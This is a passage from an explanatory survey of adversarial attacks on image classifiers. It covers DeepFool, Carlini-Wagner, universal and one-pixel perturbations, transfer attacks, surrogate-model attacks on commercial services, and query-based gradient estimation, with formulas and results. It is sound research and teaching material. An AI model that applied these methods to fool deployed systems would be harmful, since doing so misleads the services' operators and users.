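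For a network trained on MNIST, both versions of the search produced unrecognisable images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence, and the direct version did so in fewer than 50 generations. ImageNet was harder. After 20,000 generations of direct search against a version of AlexNet, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59 per cent, though 45 classes had images that scored at least 99 per cent. The indirect version reached a median of 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations, compared with 86.7 per cent for real photographs that the network classified correctly. Following the input gradient instead also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99 per cent confidence.

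Many of the indirect images had some features of the objects they were labeled as. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Viewers who know the label can often see where it came from. In many cases, removing some of the repeated elements slightly lowered the network's confidence, which suggested to Nguyen and colleagues that the network relied on local details and made little use of an object's overall structure. They also entered some of the images in a juried art exhibition at the University of Wyoming, where the images were accepted and won an award.

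Retraining gave mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling images to the training data as an extra class, trained a new network and ran the search again. On MNIST, the search still found new fooling images after 15 rounds of this. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent, but the new network had partly learned to spot the style of the images. It put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the breeding website in the fooling class.

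Goodfellow and colleagues replied in an appendix to their paper that such an elaborate search was unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet. They drew every pixel value at random from a bell curve and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50 per cent. A maxout network trained on MNIST made this error on 98.35 per cent of 10,000 noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8 per cent. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the error rate was 93.4 per cent. Softmax regression, a shallow linear model, also failed on 59.8 per cent of the noise images, while the RBF network made no errors.

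The comparison with Nguyen and colleagues is not quite fair. About half the values from such a bell curve are negative, so the noise lies outside the range of real MNIST images, and a linear model becomes more confident the further out an input lies. The labels were also very uneven, with "frog" making up nearly half of the CIFAR-10 network's errors and "airplane" none. Nguyen and colleagues took on the harder task of finding an image for every class. Goodfellow and colleagues could do this on CIFAR-10 by adding a single gradient step to the noise. This produced the chosen class in 75.3 per cent of attempts on average, and in 24.7 per cent for airplanes, the hardest class.

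Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, later proved a general version of the claim. A ReLU network, whose units set negative values to zero, divides the input space into finitely many regions, and its logits are exactly linear within each one. An input that moves in a straight line away from zero eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, every logit changes at a constant rate, one outgrows the rest, and its softmax probability approaches 1. In an RBF network, the probabilities become nearly equal instead. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that an extra class can prevent the effect if it is designed to outweigh all the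 original classes far from the data.

Meaningless images also fool CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with descriptions. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and followed the gradient until CLIP's similarity score for a description reached 0.6. Real photographs score about 0.3 for a short description such as "an image of a cat". The resulting images still looked like noise, and by one measure they varied along more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one kind of scene. Using a string of random letters as the description gave the same result. The dimension count is high partly because the starting noise varies in every dimension, but the experiment shows that CLIP's best matches include a vast number of images with no visible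 content.

### What the linear argument leaves unexplained

The formula ε × m × n suggests that larger images are easier to attack. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the original image's score grows with n too. Suppose an image has a score of 10 and the attacker can shift that score by 5. If every pixel is replaced by four identical pixels, each with the original pixel's weight, the score is 40 and the shift is 20, so the attacker has gained nothing. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7 per cent, and the perturbations that fooled them looked equally strong.

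The average weight also changes with the number of pixels. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that in common networks before training, the sum of the gradient's magnitudes, which corresponds to m × n, grows only with the square root of n. Four times as many pixels would therefore only double the attacker's effect.

For a linear classifier with weights w, the smallest L2 change that moves an input x to the decision boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) concludes that small adversarial perturbations are possible when |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖. A large number of inputs makes this more likely but does not guarantee it. Tanay and Griffin built a counterexample with 100-by-100-pixel images whose left half was always noise and whose right half was either black or white. The linear classifier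 ignored the noise and weighted the right half evenly. An attacker had to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary, and people would also see such an image as halfway between the two classes.

They also doubted that the attacks on digits and on photographs were the same phenomenon. The perturbation that fools a linear classifier on 3s and 7s is plainly visible and resembles the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, whereas the one that fools GoogLeNet looks like static. *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* partly answers this doubt. Its linear classifier, trained on photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, gave wrong labels with 100 per cent confidence after almost invisible changes. But that classifier was right on only 2.8 per cent of unaltered images. A stronger penalty on large weights made the necessary changes easier to see and lowered the accuracy to 1.6 per cent. The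 size of the change needed therefore depends on how training sets the weights, which the linear argument does not explain.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) supports the linear view for deep networks. It proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at an L2 distance of roughly ‖x‖/√n, and that one gradient step finds them. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that distance is about a quarter of one per cent of ‖x‖. The proof applies to untrained networks with a fixed number of layers whose width does not grow too fast.

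Trained networks fit the argument less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced a way to find every point on a line between two images where a network switches from one linear piece to another. The paper applied it to MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, on the line from a test image to its fast gradient sign version. The line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. Using the gradient at the original image to approximate the gradients further along gave an average error of over 250 per cent. A single step can still succeed because the method uses only the signs of the gradient, and it can work even when many of those signs are wrong.

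Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks were more linear than ordinary ones, with up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance. If too much linearity caused the weakness, these networks should have been less linear.

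## How small can the change be, and can the attacker choose the answer?

The fast gradient sign method shows that a network is easy to fool, but it doesn't search for the smallest change that fools it, and the original version doesn't let the attacker choose which label the network outputs. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers developed slower attacks that found smaller changes, and most of them also let the attacker choose the label.

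### The nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, defined a classifier's robustness at an image as the L2 norm of the smallest perturbation that changes its label. A linear classifier with two classes chooses by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, where b is a constant. The shortest path to its boundary, where f = 0, meets the boundary at a right angle, which gives an exact formula for the perturbation:

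r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

Suppose an image has two pixel values, (0.8, 0.9), and f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. The score is 2.4 + 3.6 − 5 = 1, and ‖w‖² is 9 + 16 = 25, so r = (−0.12, −0.16), which has a norm of 0.2. The new image, (0.68, 0.74), has a score of 0, which puts it on the boundary. To cross the boundary, DeepFool lengthens the final perturbation by 2 per cent, which lowers the score to −0.02 and changes the label.

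For a deep network, DeepFool uses the input gradient in place of w. It takes the step that would reach the boundary if the network were linear, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats until the label changes. In the tests, this took fewer than three steps.

With many classes, there is a boundary for each rival class, and the algorithm estimates the distance to each one:

distance to class k ≈ (lead over class k) / ‖difference between the two gradients‖

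DeepFool then steps towards the nearest boundary, which need not belong to the runner-up. If the runner-up trails by 1 and its gradient difference has a norm of 4, its boundary is 0.25 away. Another class that trails by 2 with a norm of 10 has a boundary only 0.2 away. The attack is untargeted because the new label depends on which boundary is nearest, and the attacker doesn't choose it.

To compare networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the L2 norm of each perturbation by that of its image and averaged the ratios. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, DeepFool's average was 0.0019, or about one five-hundredth. The fast gradient sign method's was 0.047, about 25 times as large. The comparison favours DeepFool, because the fast method limits the L-infinity norm, not L2. The researchers also ran the fast method with a single ε for the whole test set, large enough to fool the network on 90 per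 cent of the images, so many images changed more than necessary. But when they adapted DeepFool to L-infinity on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the fast method's perturbations were still about two to three times as large.

The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy's group came much closer to DeepFool. On one CIFAR-10 network, its perturbation size was 0.024, compared with DeepFool's 0.023, but it took more than 50 seconds per image instead of 1.1. DeepFool doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation either, so its figures are upper limits on the smallest change that would fool the network.

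### A few pixels changed by a lot

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) tried to reach a label chosen in advance by changing as few pixels as possible, each by as much as necessary. Their attack computes how each class's score responds to each pixel. Let α be the derivative of the target class's score with respect to a given pixel, and β the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes' scores. Brightening the pixel helps the attacker if α is positive and β is negative, and the attack ranks the pixels that meet both conditions by −αβ. Papernot and colleagues called this ranking an adversarial saliency map.

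Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack looks for pairs. Suppose one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, whose product has a magnitude of about 26.6. The algorithm turns the best pair fully white, removes it from the search and computes the derivatives again. It stops when the network outputs the target label or when it has changed 14.5 per cent of the pixels.

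Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet, a small convolutional network for reading digits. They tried to make it misread each of 30,000 MNIST images as each of the nine wrong digits, and succeeded in 97.1 per cent of the 270,000 attempts. A successful attack changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average and took less than a second. A version that turned pixels black worked in only 64.7 per cent of attempts.

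The white specks are easy to see, but people could still read the digits. In an online test, participants correctly identified 95.3 per cent of the unaltered digits. They identified about 90 per cent of the altered digits when the attack had changed less than 14.29 per cent of the pixels, and 71 per cent when it had changed more.

The search for pairs is too slow for photographs. Carlini and Wagner calculated that one step on an image for Inception v3 would require checking about 2³⁶ (69 billion) pairs.

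### Many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, made a simpler improvement while preparing images to print and photograph. Their basic iterative method repeats the fast gradient sign method with a small step α:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α sign(gₙ))

Here gₙ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image xₙ. The Clip function keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1. With ε = 8, they took ten steps, and a pixel value that began at 100 stayed between 92 and 108.

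A targeted version of the attack pushes the image toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which avoids trivial errors such as confusing two breeds of dog. The formula is the same, except that it uses the loss for the target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

They tested the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Inception v3. The fast method halved the network's accuracy even at ε = 2, but raising ε to 32 hardly lowered it further. Accuracy approached zero only near ε = 128, where people could no longer recognise the pictures either. The iterative methods made finer changes, and the least-likely-class version made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small ε. They measured how often the network misclassified an image, but not how often it chose the target label.

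### The attack of Carlini and Wagner

Carlini and Wagner wanted an attack strong enough to test defences. Like Szegedy's group, they combined the size of the change and a loss in one formula:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

They compared seven versions of the loss f. The best one uses the logits Z, with t for the target class:

f(x′) = max(0, highest logit of any other class − Zₜ(x′))

If an image has logits of 4 for "pig", 1 for "airliner" and 0 for "dog", and the target is "airliner", f starts at 3. It reaches zero when the logit for "airliner" equals the logit for "pig". From then on, the optimiser only has to make the perturbation as small as it can. A variant lets f fall to a negative number, −κ, instead of stopping at zero. The target's logit then has to lead by κ, which makes the network more confident in the wrong label.

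Three of the other losses used probabilities and reached only 44 to 55 per cent of randomly chosen targets on MNIST. The target's probability is tiny at the original image, and so is its gradient. A value of c large enough to start the search is then about a million times too large near the boundary, where the size of the change has almost no influence on the optimisation. The usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the target's probability, always succeeded but produced about 25 per cent more distortion than the logit loss. Carlini and Wagner give the same explanation, but it fits this loss less well because the slope of −log p with respect to the target's logit is −(1 − p), which is steepest when p is tiny.

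Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after each step interferes with optimisers that build up momentum from earlier steps. Clipping inside the formula can leave a value stuck beyond the limit, where its gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner avoided both problems with a change of variables:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The optimiser adjusts w, which can be any number. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel value stays between 0 and 1. For example, a pixel value of 0.9 corresponds to w = 1.1, and raising w to 3 brings it to 0.998. Standard optimisers can therefore search without limits on w. Carlini and Wagner mostly used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable.

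If the constant c is too small, the optimiser leaves the image almost unchanged and the attack fails, but if it is too large, the perturbation is larger than necessary. In the formula of Szegedy's group, c multiplied the size of the change, but here it multiplies the loss, so the attacker wants the smallest c that works. A binary search finds it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. In 70 per cent of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5 per cent of the best that any value of c produced. In the comparison of losses, the search ran for 20 rounds of 10,000 steps each, so one image could take up to 200,000 gradients, compared with one for the fast gradient sign method.

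The attack also starts from several random points near the image, in case one search gets stuck. It then rounds every pixel value to a whole number. If rounding changes the label, the attack adjusts one value at a time until the classifier gives the target label again, which worked every time. An ordinary image file can therefore store these adversarial examples, unlike the panda image.

The other two norms needed different algorithms. L0 has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack runs the L2 attack on all pixels, finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the result, and freezes it at its original value. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails on the remaining pixels. The saliency-map attack instead starts with no pixels and adds more.

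L-infinity distance depends only on the largest change to any pixel, so gradient descent reduces one pixel's change while another's grows, and makes little progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold τ, and lowered τ by 10% whenever all the changes were below it.

They tested 1,000 images from each dataset, using Inception v3 for ImageNet. The table gives the average change needed to reach a randomly chosen target, with L2 and L-infinity on the scale from 0 to 1. The success rate was 100 per cent unless the table gives another figure.

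| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | Carlini and Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0 (pixels) | Saliency map, using logits | 56 | 58 | too slow to run |
| L2 | Carlini and Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L-infinity | Carlini and Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L-infinity | Iterative gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| L-infinity | Fast gradient sign | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

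The 410 pixels are fewer than 0.5 per cent of an ImageNet picture. An L2 norm of 0.96, spread over 268,203 numbers, is a root-mean-square change of about half a level. Carlini and Wagner also tried 100 targets per ImageNet picture and recorded the hardest. Even for those targets, their attacks always succeeded, with average changes of 5,200 pixels for L0, 2.22 for L2 and 0.01 for L-infinity. An attacker with full access to these networks could therefore choose practically any label.

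Two of their claims overstate their results. They write that their attacks were never worse than earlier ones, but for the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, the iterative gradient sign method needed a smaller L-infinity change, 0.0078 compared with 0.0092. They also write that they could give an ImageNet picture any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of one level, or 0.004. That was enough for the easiest targets, but a random target took about 1.5 levels on average, and the hardest about 2.6.

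### Weak attacks made networks look robust

An attack can only set an upper limit on a network's robustness, because a better attack may succeed where it fails. A researcher who used only the fast gradient sign method would have found that targeted attacks on Inception v3 work 2 per cent of the time, when the true figure was close to 100 per cent.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had warned of this in 2015. They trained a CIFAR-10 network further on examples from the fast gradient sign method, then measured its robustness with both that method and DeepFool. The fast method exaggerated the benefit of the training and missed a loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first pass through the data.

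Weak attacks could also mislead researchers about what networks had learned. Papernot and colleagues started their attack from a black image and produced one picture for each digit. The 0, 2, 3 and 5 were clearly recognisable, which suggested that the attack had found the features that matter for each digit. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their stronger attacks, none of the pictures looked like digits.

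A defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it every time. Later defences have also appeared stronger than they were. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examined one that had seemed to limit attacks on CIFAR-10 to an 11 per cent success rate. Correcting one line of the evaluation code raised the rate to 100 per cent.

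### Copying the inside of another image

All these attacks aimed at the final label. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, aimed at the numbers inside the network. They took a source image and an unrelated guide image, and looked for a small change that would make the network process the source as if it were the guide:

minimise ‖φₖ(I) − φₖ(guide)‖², subject to ‖I − source‖∞ < 10 levels

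Here φₖ(I) is the output of layer k for the image I. The formula contains no class label. They solved it with L-BFGS. They mostly used CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, and usually chose a layer near the end of the network.

In a test with 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures, CaffeNet still gave the altered image the guide's label in 95 per cent of cases, and never gave it the source's. Other networks gave the guide's label in 97 to 100 per cent of cases. No trace of the guide was visible in the altered images.

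The internal match was also close. For each altered image, Sabour and colleagues found the three training images from the guide's class with the most similar internal values. In 71 per cent of the CaffeNet pairs, these were the same three images as for the guide. When they reconstructed pictures from the internal values, those from the early layers looked more like the source, and those from the later layers looked more like the guide.

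Statistical tests showed that the altered images' internal values were typical of real photographs close to the guide, whereas attacks on the label alone might have worked by pushing images into odd regions that the training data didn't cover. A program that looks for unusual values in those layers would therefore have little to detect in the altered images. The result also matters for captioning systems, because the decoder receives only the encoder's output. If that output matches another photograph's, the decoder has no information from which to describe the actual image.

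Control was weaker in the early layers. To match those, Sabour and colleagues had to allow larger changes, which became easier to see.

### One perturbation for most images

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found patterns that each changed a network's label for most photographs.

The algorithm starts with an empty pattern v and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If adding v already changes an image's label, it moves on to the next image. Otherwise it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would change the label, and adds that to v. If v then exceeds the size limit, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest pattern within the limit. It goes through the set repeatedly until v fools the classifier on enough of the images.

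"Universal adversarial perturbations" built patterns from 10,000 ImageNet training images, changing each pixel value by at most ten levels, and tested them on the 50,000 validation images. The patterns changed the label of 93.7 per cent of the validation images for VGG-F, 93.3 per cent for CaffeNet, 84.0 per cent for ResNet-152, a much deeper network, and about 78 per cent for GoogLeNet and two other networks. With an L2 limit of 2,000, about 4 per cent of the norm of a typical image, the pattern for CaffeNet changed the label of 85.6 per cent of the images, compared with about 10 per cent for random noise of the same norm. These rates count every change of label, including cases where the original label was already wrong.

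An attacker who has such a pattern only needs to add it to each new picture, without further computation. A small sample of images is enough to make the pattern. For GoogLeNet, a pattern built from 500 images, one for every two classes, changed the labels of more than 30 per cent of the validation images.

But the attacker does not choose the new label. The classifier gave most of the altered images one of a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images.

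They also investigated why one pattern works on so many pictures. For each picture, the smallest adversarial perturbation points at the nearest boundary. Most of these directions lay close to a small set of shared directions. If they had nothing in common, no single pattern could do much better than noise. A random mixture of the 100 most important shared directions, again with a norm of 2,000, fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38 per cent of new images. After further training on images with universal perturbations, VGG-F was fooled by a newly computed pattern on 76.2 per cent of images, down from 93.7 per cent. A second round of training brought no further improvement.

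### A single pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, let the attacker change only one pixel, but to any colour. Their attack needs only the network's output probabilities, as did the evolutionary search that produced the fooling images. It uses differential evolution to find the pixel.

Each candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search begins with 400 random candidates. It makes each new candidate from three existing ones by adding half the difference between two of them to the third. The new candidate replaces an old one if it gives the target class a higher probability. The search runs for up to 100 generations.

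Su and colleagues tested three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 pictures. They used two versions of the test set, and the results differ greatly:

| Test | All-convolutional | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle version, any wrong label | 68.7% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Kaggle version, any wrong label, random search | 49.7% | 41.7% | 15.6% |
| Original version, any wrong label | 22.6% | 35.2% | 31.4% |
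| Original version, chosen label | 3.6% | 4.9% | 6.0% |

The Kaggle version, from a machine-learning competition, includes blurred, rotated and otherwise damaged pictures, and the test on it included images that the networks already misclassified. The original version is cleaner, and there Su and colleagues attacked only images that the networks had classified correctly. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) later adopted the same rule. The lower figures are therefore the better measure of the attack. One pixel could change the label of about a quarter to a third of the images, but seldom to a label the attacker chose. The search for chosen labels was shorter, with 300 candidates and 50 generations, so a longer one might have succeeded somewhat more often.

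The changed pixel is fairly easy to see. On the Kaggle images, its colour values shifted by an average of 123 to 145 levels. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes a version of the attack that alters five pixels, but by an average of only 19 levels per colour value.

The attack's success also depends heavily on the size of the picture. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, while the ImageNet pictures in Su and colleagues' last test had 51,529. That test used a version of AlexNet that classified only 57 per cent of unaltered images correctly. The attack changed its label for 16 per cent of 150 pictures, and the network's average confidence in the new label was 23 per cent.

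A weighted sum can change as much from one large change as from many small ones. This weakens Su and colleagues' argument that their one-pixel results cast doubt on the linear explanation of adversarial examples, in which many small changes add up. Moving a pixel's three colour values by 130 levels each has the same effect on the sum as moving 390 values of equal weight by one level. Those 390 values are about an eighth of the values in a CIFAR-10 image but only one in 400 of those in the ImageNet pictures, which may be why the attack worked less often on ImageNet.

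## Do images made to fool one model fool another?

Most of the attacks described so far need the target model's gradients, which a company can keep private. An attacker without them can make adversarial examples for a different model and try them on the target. An adversarial example is said to transfer when it fools a model other than the one it was made for. Researchers noticed this in the first experiments with adversarial examples on deep networks.

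### The same digits fool different networks

Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000. They trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C each had two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. They then altered the test digits to fool each network, using the smallest changes they could find, and tested the altered images on the other two. In a further test, they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale.

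| Digits altered for | Size of change | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

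The networks misread about 2 per cent of unaltered digits, so the noise made almost no difference. The smallest adversarial changes caused more errors, but not many more except when images made to fool A were shown to B. This is unsurprising, because the search for the smallest change stops just past one network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further on.

With the enlarged changes, almost every altered digit transferred between A and B, which had different layers but the same training images. The rate was 27 to 43 per cent between A and C, which had the same layers but different training images, so the training data mattered more than the layer sizes. But C shared no training images with A or B, and the error rates were still at least eight times those for noise. Some of the weakness must come from what the two halves share as samples of the same kind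 of handwriting.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also examined whether fooled models give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a maxout network and gave them to softmax regression, which is linear, and to an RBF network, which compares images with stored reference points. Among the digits that both models got wrong, softmax regression chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6 per cent of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would match 11 per cent of the time, although chance agreement would be higher if the wrong answers cluster on a few digits.

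Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that all these networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Such a classifier learns similar weights from different samples of the data, so a perturbation that fools one network should also fool others. The high agreement with softmax regression fits this idea. The RBF network was often not fooled at all, and it gave the same wrong label as the maxout network for only 16 per cent of the digits that had fooled the maxout network. The researchers accepted that their hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

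### Training a stand-in for a hidden model

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, turned transfer into an attack on commercial services. Their attacker sees only the label that the service gives to each image, and has very few images to start with. The attack trains a surrogate model in rounds:

1. Collect a few images, such as ten of each digit, and ask the service to label them.
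2. Train the surrogate on these images and labels.
3. Make a new version of each image by moving every pixel value by 0.1, up or down according to the sign of the surrogate's gradient for the service's label.
4. Ask the service to label the new images, add them to the collection, and train the surrogate again.

The new images lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so their labels help the attacker locate the service's decision boundaries. Papernot and colleagues also tried random noise as a source of new images, but surrogates could not learn from it. The collection doubles in each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker then applies the fast gradient sign method to the surrogate and sends the results to the service.

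MetaMind, Amazon and Google ran services that trained a classifier on whatever data a customer uploaded, without revealing the model. Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST to each service and attacked the resulting classifiers with ε = 0.3.

| Service | Surrogate | Queries | Errors on altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | Neural network, starting from 100 digits drawn on a trackpad | 6,400 | 78.72% |
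| MetaMind | Neural network, starting from 150 MNIST test digits | 9,600 | 84.24% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% |
| Amazon | Neural network | 6,400 | 96.78% |
| Google | Logistic regression | 800 | 88.94% |
| Google | Neural network | 6,400 | 97.17% |

The figure of 9,600 comes from doubling 150 images six times. The researchers cut the queries for Amazon and Google to 2,000 by making new images from only some of the existing ones in later rounds and by periodically reversing the step. Error rates were 92 to 98 per cent.

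The attacks worked even with inaccurate surrogates. The two used against MetaMind classified only 67 and 81 per cent of ordinary test digits correctly. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that adversarial examples also transfer between different types of classifier, so the surrogate did not need to be the same kind of model as the target.

These were easy targets, however. An ε of 0.3, about 77 levels, is plainly visible, though people can still read the digits. The services' classifiers already misread 5 to 8 per cent of ordinary digits, and Amazon's documentation showed that its model was a form of logistic regression, which is linear. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service was not Cloud Vision, the ready-made image classifier that Google had trained on its own data.

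An attacker can also use a surrogate to get past defences that only hide the gradient. When Papernot and colleagues protected a network with defensive distillation, the fast gradient sign method failed when applied to the network directly, but images it made using a surrogate fooled the network. Distillation had shrunk the network's gradients near the training images, but the surrogate's gradients were still usable.

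### Photographs and chosen labels

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) was the first large study of transfer on ImageNet. It used five networks (three versions of ResNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. For targeted attacks, the researchers picked a label far from the true one for each photograph.

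Very small changes, with a root-mean-square size of 1.2 to 1.6 levels, always fooled the network they were made for but fooled other networks on at most 16 per cent of the photographs. Changes of about 23 levels fooled other networks on 61 to 95 per cent of the photographs, while random noise of that size caused errors on 14 to 33 per cent.

Targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen label, rarely transferred to other networks. An attack of about 23 levels always succeeded on the network it was made for, but other networks gave the target label for at most 4 per cent of the photographs. Raising the size to 31 levels didn't help.

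Liu and colleagues then attacked several networks at once. With Jᵢ(x′) as the probability that network i gives the target label, they looked for an image x′ that solves

minimise −log(α₁J₁(x′) + α₂J₂(x′) + … + αₖJₖ(x′)) + λ · d(x, x′)

The weights α add up to 1, and d measures the change from the original image x. In practice they used equal weights, set λ to zero, and controlled the size of the change through the optimiser's step size. They reasoned that an image that fools four networks is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them.

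They attacked four of the networks at a time and tested the result on the fifth:

| Network left out of the attack | Target label, one network attacked | Target label, four networks attacked | Any wrong label, four networks attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 95% |

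The three ResNets were the easiest to steer, and when each was tested, two of the four attacked networks were also ResNets. GoogLeNet, which had no close relative among the others, was the hardest. The targeted attacks on four networks changed the photographs by about 30 levels, and the untargeted ones by about 17. Carlini and Wagner needed a change of only half a level when they had full access to a network.

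Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial service that tags photographs. They knew nothing about its model or training data and did not train a substitute model on its answers. Clarifai's list of tags also differed from ImageNet's. Of the targeted images made with VGG-16 alone, 57 per cent received tags unrelated to the real content, and 2 per cent received tags close to the target. For images made with four networks, the figures were 76 and 18 per cent. One photograph of rose hips, altered to be classified as a "stupa" (a Buddhist monument), received the tags "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". The percentages are approximate because the researchers judged by eye which tags counted as close.

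### Estimating the gradient from the outputs

Many services return a confidence score for each label, and an attacker can use these scores to estimate the target's own gradient. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did this by changing one pixel value at a time:

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here f is the attacker's loss, eᵢ picks out pixel value i, and h is a small step, 0.0001. If the loss is 2.0003 after the step up and 1.9999 after the step down, the estimated gradient is 0.0004/0.0002 = 2.

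The loss is a version of Carlini and Wagner's that uses log-probabilities instead of logits. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, because softmax divides every class's value by the same total, which cancels out in the subtraction.

This method needs many queries. Estimating the gradient takes two per pixel value, so one full gradient for Inception v3 would take 536,406. Chen and colleagues therefore updated 128 randomly chosen values at a time. For large pictures, they searched for a perturbation of only 32 by 32 pixels and stretched it over the whole image, moving to finer grids if that failed.

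On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO made the target model give the attacker's chosen label in 97 to 99 per cent of attempts, with changes to the images about as small as those of the white-box attack. Images made on surrogate models with the same architecture as the target succeeded at most 27 per cent of the time on MNIST and 11 per cent on CIFAR-10. But the surrogates needed only a few thousand labels in total, while running ZOO on one MNIST digit could take 768,000 queries.

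ZOO made Inception v3 mislabel 88.9 per cent of 150 photographs, using up to 384,000 queries for each. In the only targeted test on this network, the attack made it label a picture of a bagel as a grand piano. Chen and colleagues chose the picture because their untargeted attack had failed on it, and the targeted attack first succeeded after about 3.9 million queries. A service could notice or charge for so many queries, whereas an attacker who relies on transfer may need to send only the finished image.

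### How much does secrecy protect?

Keeping a model secret is weak protection against an attacker who wants any wrong answer and can accept a visible change to the image. It protects better against an attacker who needs a small change or a particular label. In the early experiments, secrecy also helped more when the attacker's surrogate model differed from the target in design or training data.

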